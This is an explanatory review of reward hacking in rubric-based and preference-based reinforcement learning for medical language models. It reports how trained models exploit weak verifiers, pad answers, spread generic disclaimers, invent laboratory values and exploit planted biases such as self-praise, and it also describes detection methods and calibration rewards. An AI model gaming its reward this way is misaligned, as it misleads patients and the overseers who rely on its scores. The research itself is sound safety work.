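Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two possible causes of reward hacking. The verifier may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may reward the wrong things even when the verifier applies it correctly. The researchers, several of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. Three stronger models that weren't used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers as a panel, using the same rubrics.

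To choose the training verifiers, they compared candidates with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's answers.

| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
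| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

The two middle columns are shares of all verdicts in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, the verifier from *Rubrics as Rewards*, as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one.

Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the verifier newly credits 20 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects eight, the share is 40%. This measure leaves out criteria that the model already satisfied, so it covers only what training has changed.

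With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger models had the same problem. With the weak verifier in medicine, the share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for both the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions.

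Results were similar on HealthBench, whose criteria were not used in this training. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, which fell into three types of error. The apixaban examples are hypothetical.

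- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion requires the answer to ask for weight and creatinine, and the verifier accepts an answer that asks only for weight.
- Treating something implied as stated (34.6%). The criterion requires a question about other medicines, and the verifier accepts "check with your prescriber" because a prescriber would probably ask.
- Matching too loosely (29.4%). The criterion requires the two-of-three rule, and the verifier accepts a remark that the dose can depend on the kidneys.

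The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often. Splitting a compound criterion into single requirements might prevent some errors of the first type, though the researchers didn't test this.

The panel is also fallible. On a separate set of medical answers graded by experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Since the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, some of the 15% to 21% may be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges, but such disagreement is less likely to explain the rise from 39% to 65%.

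### Higher scores and worse answers

Accurate verdicts on the criteria didn't guarantee better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained in the strong-verifier run with the untrained model's. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

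Without the rubric, the judges also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The weak verifier did more damage, with overall quality falling about twice as far in medicine.

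The proposed cause is the content of the rubrics. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the verifier has to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria against errors and other unwanted content had 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might be false, misleading or bloated.

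After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, probably because a model can attach nearly the same disclaimer to any answer. For criteria against errors and unwanted content, the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

When the model's answer to a prompt met more inclusion criteria, it also tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims. The proportion of incorrect claims hardly changed, so the longer answers apparently contain more errors because they make more claims, not because each claim is less reliable. The additional errors are still bad for a patient, who may act on any one of them.

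On HealthBench conversations the effect was weaker. Completeness rose by 0.84, factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality fell by only 0.24. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to criteria against errors and unwanted content, which fits the proposed cause. But this evidence is correlational, and the researchers didn't test their explanation directly by training on rubrics with more weight on errors. They ran each setting once, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs, and all the judges were models.

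The instructions to the judges may also have widened the gap. The judges had to rate a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness counts errors, with the lowest rating for five or more false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. These instructions are reasonable for medicine, but they gave the judges a standard even without the rubric.

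### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, found the same reversal in three training runs per setting, so the earlier experiment's single-run results were probably not due to chance. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria, then measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is the score on a separate group of HealthBench physician-consensus criteria that the researchers kept out of training. One of these requires a clear emergency referral that isn't buried in text. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria.

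The paper attributes the problem to the weighted sum, because an answer that misses the most important point can make up the lost reward by covering easier ones. To test this incentive before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

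Their remedy, the protocol-level rubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the answer satisfies every criterion in it:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, ignoring minus signs, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $i$ or avoids the fault it describes. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all of the group's points.

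In the apixaban rubric, one group could contain the dosing rule, the request for weight and creatinine, and the ban on inventing information, worth 23 points in total. The other could contain the remaining three criteria, worth 10. The answer that asks a question back meets every criterion in only the first group and scores 23/33 = 0.70, while the padded answer that gives a dose does so in only the second and scores 10/33 = 0.30. The gap grows from 0.24 under the weighted sum to 0.40.

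Grouping also changes which improvements raise the expected reward most. Suppose a group has two easy criteria, each of which the model satisfies 90% of the time, and a hard one it satisfies 10% of the time. If these are independent, a small improvement on an easy criterion raises the expected reward by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 of the group's weight per unit of probability. The same improvement on the hard criterion raises it by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, nine times as much. With a weighted sum, both improvements raise the expected reward equally if the criteria have equal weights.

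| Training of Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Grouping the criteria without rewording them reversed about a third of the fall. This supports the paper's account. It also means Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is incomplete, because the rubric's content didn't change.

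The full method raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum, but still left it 17 points below its level before training. Points from different groups still add up, so extra material can still raise the reward, and answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Giving a single grade for the whole list of criteria, the implicit version from *Rubrics as Rewards*, did just as well on coverage and appropriateness and needs no grouping. Fine-tuning on a published set of example answers, without a reward, scored 66.3 on appropriateness but lowered MedQA accuracy from 65.2% to 59.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not physicians, scored both coverage and appropriateness.

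### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, train a model on one class of criteria at a time instead of adding different classes into a single reward. One stage might reward only completeness, the next only accuracy, and later ones following instructions, awareness of context and quality of communication. In a weighted sum, good completeness can make up for poor accuracy, but it can't in a stage that rewards only accuracy.

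On HealthBench, four Qwen3 models trained this way scored 0.011 to 0.026 higher than the same models trained with a weighted sum. The smallest scored 0.576 instead of 0.556, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.788 instead of 0.762. The gains are small but probably real, since the scores are averages over five runs. The researchers attribute them to larger differences between the rewards in a group of answers, because averaging unlike criteria shrinks those differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which largely cancels any change in that spread. The researchers didn't test whether judges without a rubric preferred the resulting answers, so it is unclear whether the method prevents the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

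A verifier can also give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more probable it finds "yes" than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, showed that criteria with equal weights then have unequal influence. If the verifier is very sure about whether an answer mentions bleeding but less sure about whether it states the dosing rule correctly, the bleeding criterion affects the total score more. Rescaling the criteria to equal influence lowered the share of answer groups that one verifier ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because it magnified the noise in the uncertain scores.

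Fan and colleagues instead cap how far any one criterion can separate two answers. The cap depends on the typical high and low scores in the current group. Of the methods they compared, this one gave the most accurate rankings and, as a GRPO reward, the best score on a writing test. They didn't use it to train a medical model, and it helps little when the verifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts.

### Criteria that follow the model's faults

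Baichuan's developers concluded that M2's rubrics were easy to exploit because they depended only on the question and never changed. Baichuan-M3 keeps a fixed core of such criteria for general direction and basic safety, and adds a second set that depends on what the model has been writing.

An automated agent looks through replies that score well but have hidden defects, and drafts criteria to penalize those defects. If many replies ended in a page of generic warnings, for example, the agent might draft a penalty for warnings unrelated to the patient's question. Medical experts then review the drafts. An approved criterion takes effect only if the model commits the fault often. Once the fault has nearly disappeared over several rounds of training, the criterion is removed so that it doesn't dilute the reward.

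This addresses the gap that Mahmoud and colleagues identified, because nobody has to predict every fault in advance. It could also supply the realistic pitfalls missing from the model-written rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Its main weakness is that a false claim never becomes a criterion if both the agent and the experts overlook it. A fault could also return after its criterion is retired.

The developers didn't test the changing criteria separately. Before the factuality penalty, M3 made fewer refuted claims than M2 (4.68% compared with 5.73%), but M3 is about seven times as large and its training differed in many other ways. M3 still needed that penalty to lower the rate further, so the changing criteria apparently didn't catch most false claims.

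### Detecting reward hacking during training

The training reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, so developers can't use it to detect the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the model learns to satisfy rubrics without having them in its prompt. In both weak-verifier runs, the gap stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could stop training at that point.

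However, the signal wouldn't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how closely the model follows the rubric. In the strong-verifier medical run, the signal kept improving to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers to those from that run.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for reward-hacking detectors by planting known biases in the verifier. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. Because they recorded the reward with and without this bonus, they could tell when the model began to exploit it. Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, three of them on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to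 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

On HealthBench, the bonus for blessings took effect after 68 steps and the bonus for self-praise after 460. Features that already tended to appear in good answers spread sooner, presumably because training was reinforcing them anyway. In medicine, a disclaimer or a long list of possible causes might spread early for the same reason.

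The researchers then gave an AI agent the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each run, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, guessed at the shortcut and searched for the step where it became common. It found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which read each step separately, missed three onsets each. The comparison included only runs in which the model exploited the bonus, so it doesn't measure false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias, whereas a real verifier has several. The agent doesn't repair the reward, but Wang and colleagues suggest using the patterns it finds to revise the reward, much as Baichuan's developers do with their changing criteria.

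## Training on preferences between answers

The writer of a rubric has to spell out what a good answer contains. Choosing the better of two answers is often easier, and the choice can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. The result is a preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question and a label marking the better one. Developers can fit a reward model to many such pairs or train the medical model on them directly.

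### Turning a pair into a training signal

A reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, the score $R$ of an answer. The usual way to fit one goes back to Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons. The difference between two scores gives the probability that the chosen answer $y_c$ beats the rejected answer $y_r$ on question $x$:

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

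Training minimizes the loss, $-\log P$. In the apixaban case, suppose the chosen answer asks for the patient's weight and creatinine, and the rejected answer states an invented creatinine of 1.1. If the reward model at first scores the chosen answer 0.5 and the rejected answer 1.5, the probability is $\sigma(0.5 - 1.5) = 0.27$ and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 2.0 and 0, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. RL can then use the reward model's score as its reward.

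Training depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a high score doesn't mean an answer is true. If both answers in a pair contain an invented laboratory value, one is still labeled as better. *ProMedical* (2026) adds that the label doesn't record how much better an answer is, or how the rater weighed safety against helpfulness.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. Its loss is

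$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences between the two probabilities. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

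Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.55 if training doubles the probability of the question and cuts the probability of the invented creatinine to a tenth of its initial value. But the loss also falls, to 0.58, if the question becomes half as likely and the invention a twentieth as likely. DPO can therefore make a good answer less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be no better.

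The label also doesn't show which difference between the answers led to the preference. The answer that includes a request for creatinine is also longer and more polite, and it ends with a referral to the prescriber. Training on many such pairs could teach a model to write long, polite replies that end with a referral, and only incidentally to stop inventing laboratory values.

### What different pairs teach

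Clinicians are the most natural source of preferences between answers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used clinicians' preferences to compare models, and the same kind of data could be used for training. These preferences reflect clinical judgment but also personal taste, and a clinician who doesn't look up a made-up trial figure may prefer the answer that contains it.

Having a model choose between answers is much cheaper than having people do it. *UltraMedical* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from eight models to each of about 100,000 medical instructions and had GPT-4 score and rank them. The eight answers to each instruction form 28 possible pairs, and dropping ties left about 1.8 million pairs in total for a reward model. For DPO, the paper paired the top answer with a random lower-ranked one. If several answers tied for first place, it used GPT-4's own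 as the top answer.

Three biomedical experts checked 1,000 held-out pairs, and the researchers kept the 777 on which at least two agreed. In 163 of these, the experts' preference differed from GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter reward model picked the better answer 80.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for a good general reward model. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 94.1% on easy pairs and 73.5% on hard ones.

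DPO on these pairs raised the average score on medical exam questions from 75.2% to 76.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 84.6% to 85.6% for a 70-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to a mismatch between the models being trained and the answers, which other models had written. In another round, the smaller model wrote its own answers and the reward model labeled them, but this added only 0.2 points to the best DPO result. The final 8-billion-parameter model also hallucinated about half as often as Llama-3-8B-Instruct on free-form clinical questions, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of DPO from that of the earlier fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's feedback works less well in medicine than in general subjects.

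Developers sometimes label pairs by a fixed rule instead of comparing the answers. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) trained a judge of answers about medical images on pairs in which the chosen answer always came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 2-billion-parameter model. A model trained on such pairs learns to resemble the larger one, including its mistakes. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025), the chosen answer was a soothing rewrite of the doctor's reply and the rejected one was the original, so the model learned a soothing tone from the pairs.

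A ranking rule can discourage a model from asking for help. *Reverse Physician-AI Relationship* (2025) trained a diagnostic model on pairs of answers ranked first by correctness and then, among equally correct answers, by how little the model relied on physicians. If a model guessed the apixaban dose correctly, that rule would rank the guess above the same dose reached by asking a physician for the patient's creatinine.

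Finally, developers can build a preference pair from a single answer, either by adding an error to a correct one or by correcting a faulty one. The two versions then differ mainly in the error, so the label gives the model a more precise signal of what to avoid.

### Removing scans that never existed

An early medical use of such pairs addressed fabricated comparisons in chest X-ray reports. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one ("the opacity has increased"), and a model trained on their reports writes the same phrases even when it has received no earlier scans of the patient.

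Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used GPT-4 to remove comparisons with prior exams from real reports. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". This gave them 19,806 pairs, each with the edited report as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one.

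Most lines in a rejected report are correct, but ordinary DPO lowers their probability as well as the comparison's. The researchers also tried giving lines without a comparison half weight or no weight, to reduce this effect. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on the edited reports alone. A radiologist or radiology resident, who didn't know which model had written which report, checked each model's reports on 33 studies for errors likely to affect the patient's care.

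| Training | Lines citing earlier scans, per report | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 64% |
| Fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| DPO, all lines weighted equally | 0.42 | 64% |
| DPO, other lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| DPO, other lines ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

Fine-tuning on the cleaner reports barely helped, so the model also needed to see the rejected versions. GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the comparisons, which may have limited every method.

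The version that removed the most invented comparisons also had the most major errors, in 28 of 33 reports compared with 21 for the starting model. Banerjee and colleagues call this a slight loss of accuracy, which seems too mild, although 33 studies is a small sample. Ordinary DPO left the share of reports with a major error at 64%, the same as the starting model. The preference pairs taught the model to avoid one kind of unsupported statement but contained little information about how to read an X-ray.

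Later work tried to put more of that information into the pairs. *CheXPO* (2025) started from a fine-tuned chest X-ray model with 73.2% accuracy. DPO on 20,000 uniformly sampled pairs raised this to 75.5%, and choosing harder examples raised it to 75.7%. Adding counterfactual rationales, apparently as rejected answers, brought it to 77.3%. The content of the rejected answers thus seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the examples.

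*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) builds its preference pairs one finding at a time. A language model corrects a generated report's description of a finding, such as pleural effusion, using the clinician's report only as a factual reference. This keeps most of the generated wording, so the corrected version shouldn't be preferred just because it sounds like a clinician wrote it.

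*Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation* (2025) uses a random report from the same dataset to serve as the rejected answer. Both reports should sound equally professional, so the consistent difference is whether the report fits the image. But two normal chest X-rays can have nearly the same report, and training would then discourage correct statements.

### Corrupting and repairing clinical summaries

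*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared adding errors to a correct discharge summary with improving a weak summary from a small model. In both cases, GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 first listed edits that added or omitted information, then applied them.

Two medical students compared 50 summaries from each trained model with those from the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. The base models, GPT-2 and Llama 2, were weak even at the time. When training used GPT-4's corrupted summaries as the rejected answers, the students judged the DPO version more factual in 78% of comparisons for GPT-2 and 60% for Llama 2. For SALT, which treats words shared by the preferred and rejected summaries separately from those that differ, the figures were 72% and 74%.

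A doctor and two medical students reviewed GPT-4's corrupting edits for ten summaries and judged that only 54% introduced a hallucination, a term the study also applied to harmful omissions. The figure was 72% for omissions but 35% for additions. The models therefore probably learned more from these pairs about avoiding omissions than about avoiding invented details.

Training on pairs of a small model's summary and GPT-4's repair of it worked worse. The reviewers preferred the repair in only 27% of comparisons, although it was labeled as better in every training pair. Llama 2 did considerably worse after training on these pairs than after fine-tuning alone.

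Seethakantha and colleagues found about half as many hallucinations in their discharge instructions after preference training. They also had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its drafts, which worked better when suspect phrases were marked first. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the unrevised drafts, 31 after revision without marks, and 22 after revision with marks from the better of two detectors. Training on pairs from the other detector also raised the clinicians' rating for relevance from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model wasn't just leaving things out.

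The gains varied more among smaller models, for which a single clinician counted the hallucinations. The count fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B.

Contradictions of the source stayed at 8 after training. The detector's misses were not the only reason, because contradictions fell to 1 when the model revised its drafts using the same detector's marks. The corrected drafts apparently contained the right information, but training on them didn't reduce contradictions for new patients. These counts are small, but leaving out unsupported details may be easier to learn than reading the record correctly.

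### Do raters prefer confident answers?

A common worry is that preference training makes models overconfident. The argument is that people comparing answers favor confident, detailed ones, reward models learn this preference, and training then raises the model's confidence whether or not it is right. If this holds in medicine, an answer that invents a creatinine value could score higher than one that asks for it.

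There is good evidence that people like detailed answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that raters often judged AI answers more complete than physicians' answers, and that patients often liked the extra detail. That detail could include an invented laboratory value, and a patient cannot easily tell that it is unsupported.

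The evidence on tone is weaker. In *But it sounded confident*, lay participants read accurate and inaccurate chatbot advice written in a confident or a tentative tone. Accuracy affected their trust most, and tone had little effect. However, participants tended to perceive the chatbot as confident in both versions, so the two may not have differed enough to test the effect of tone well. They also rated advice on its own, and tone might matter more when two answers appear side by side.

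Two studies suggest that people's ratings of medical advice depend on more than its content, though their findings on AI point in opposite directions. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* describes an MIT study in which patients often trusted AI recommendations more than clinicians', even when the AI was wrong. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical advice under different labels, and participants rated it less reliable when the label mentioned AI.

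Physicians can catch errors that patients miss. In a 2024 study by Armbruster and colleagues, which the systematic review covers, physicians rated a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful and scored them lower for usefulness or correctness. Whether raters favor a confident but wrong answer probably depends on whether they can recognize the error.

### Do reward models and training amplify it?

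In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of each answer that differed only in an added line stating a confidence score. The score was chosen at random from 7 to 10 in one copy and from 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. This is strong evidence of a bias toward high stated confidence, though a number on a separate line isn't the same as an assured tone.

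Evidence that training amplifies the bias is more mixed. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training with PPO, the RL method that GRPO simplifies, raises expected calibration error (ECE). ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. In their results, however, PPO lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, while it raised ECE slightly in most comparisons for Mistral-7B.

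The table, which covers Llama3-8B on a set of common-sense questions, helps explain this. The fourth column estimates the model's average confidence by adding its ECE to its accuracy, which is exact if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. AUC is the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

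| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.582 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| Same, with a corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.557 |
| Same, with a corrected reward calculation | 77.0% | 0.046 | 82% | 0.584 |

With ordinary PPO, confidence hardly changed, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. When some training prompts asked for a confidence score, the biased reward model could favor high scores directly, and confidence rose to nearly 100% for both right and wrong answers. So preference training can greatly amplify overconfidence, but mainly when the scored answers contain the feature that the reward model overrates. The experiments used general questions, so they don't show how large the effect would be in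 medicine.

### Correcting the reward for confidence

The corrected reward model in the table gets additional training on two copies of each answer in a pair, one with high confidence attached and one with low. It is trained to score the high-confidence copy higher if the answer was chosen and the low-confidence copy higher if it was rejected. In the apixaban pair, the answer with the invented creatinine should score higher with a confidence of 2 than with a confidence of 9.

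Training on preferences needs no reference answers, but a correct answer may be rejected because it is rude or incomplete. The reward model would then learn to favor low confidence in a true statement.

The corrected calculation leaves the reward model alone. A program removes the confidence line, scores the answer without it, and adjusts the score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score without the line, $\Delta$ is a running average of these scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1.0 and the average is 0.4, a confidence of 0.9 gives 1.48 and a confidence of 0.1 gives 0.52. If the answer scores 0 instead, the same confidences give −0.32 and 0.32.

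The adjustment is linear in $s$, so the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 0% or 100%, even when the model is unsure. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem. Neither correction made confidence noticeably more informative on these questions than it was after ordinary PPO, as the AUC column shows. They mostly lowered confidence for all answers. A version for DPO did better on professional exam questions, where it cut Mistral-7B's ECE from 0.43 to 0.26 and raised AUC from 0.50 to 0.55, which is slightly better than chance.

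### Asking whether a listener would rightly accept the answer

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) changed how the pairs are ranked. They sampled ten answers from Mistral-7B to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, playing a listener who doesn't know the answer, read each reply with the answer blanked out and estimated from the wording whether to accept it.

Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects share the top rank. Right answers that it rejects come next, and wrong answers that it accepts come last. Ranking answers this way produced about 14,000 pairs for DPO. The confident answer with the invented creatinine value would come last under this ranking if the dose depends on missing facts according to the reference. "Perhaps 5 mg, but I don't have your creatinine" would rank higher, because its wording would make a listener less likely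 to accept it.

The researchers then asked five people to accept or reject answers to 100 questions, excluding questions whose answers they already knew. They accepted 17 wrong answers, down from 32, and 30 right answers, down from 31. On a separate automatic test, the model declined to answer 25% of the time, up from under 1%, although it was trained on no examples of declining. On questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Training on correctness alone raised truthfulness only to 0.39, so much of the gain came from the listener.

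Because the two best outcomes tie, the ranking never favors a right answer over a wrong one that sounds appropriately unsure. A medical version would need another reward for getting more answers right and, for some questions, a different order of harms. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues treat accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, which is sensible for a drug dose. But rejecting a right answer could be the deadlier mistake if a model correctly tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and its wording leads them to ignore the advice.

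## Rewarding honest confidence figures

Confidence is easier to score when a model states it as a number than when it conveys it through tone. If a model answers the apixaban question with "5 mg twice daily, 70% sure", a verifier can check the dose against the reference answer, and a formula can then score the 70% against whether the dose was correct. The reward can therefore penalize a confident error more than a hesitant one.

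### Calibration, accuracy and separation

A model is calibrated if about 70% of its answers at 70% confidence are right, and likewise for every other figure. ECE measures how far it falls short, usually over ten groups of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\text{acc}_b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

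A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be inaccurate. If it is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence, its ECE is 0. AUC measures whether right answers tend to get higher confidence figures than wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. The table compares three imaginary models that each get 60 of 100 questions right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
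|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence figure, like the one in the middle row, can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A pharmacist with time to check half the answers couldn't use it to choose which ones to check. With the model in the last row, the pharmacist could check the 50 answers given 30% confidence and catch 35 of the 40 errors.

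A model can also get a good ECE by accident. Damani and colleagues describe a model trained with a binary reward that stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer. On one set of common-sense questions, it happened to be right about 90% of the time, so it seemed well calibrated there.

The Brier score, introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The score improves with both calibration and separation. Unlike ECE, it can be computed for a single answer, so it can be part of a reward.

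### Correctness minus the Brier score

A binary reward ignores the stated confidence and favors guessing. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from it:

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

Here $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The reward is therefore $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81, and at 50% they are 0.75 and −0.25.

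If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

The last form shows that the average reward falls by the squared difference between the stated figure $c$ and the true probability $p$, so the model earns the most by honestly stating $c = p$. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, stating 50% earns 0.45 and stating 100% earns 0.40. A score for stated probabilities with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

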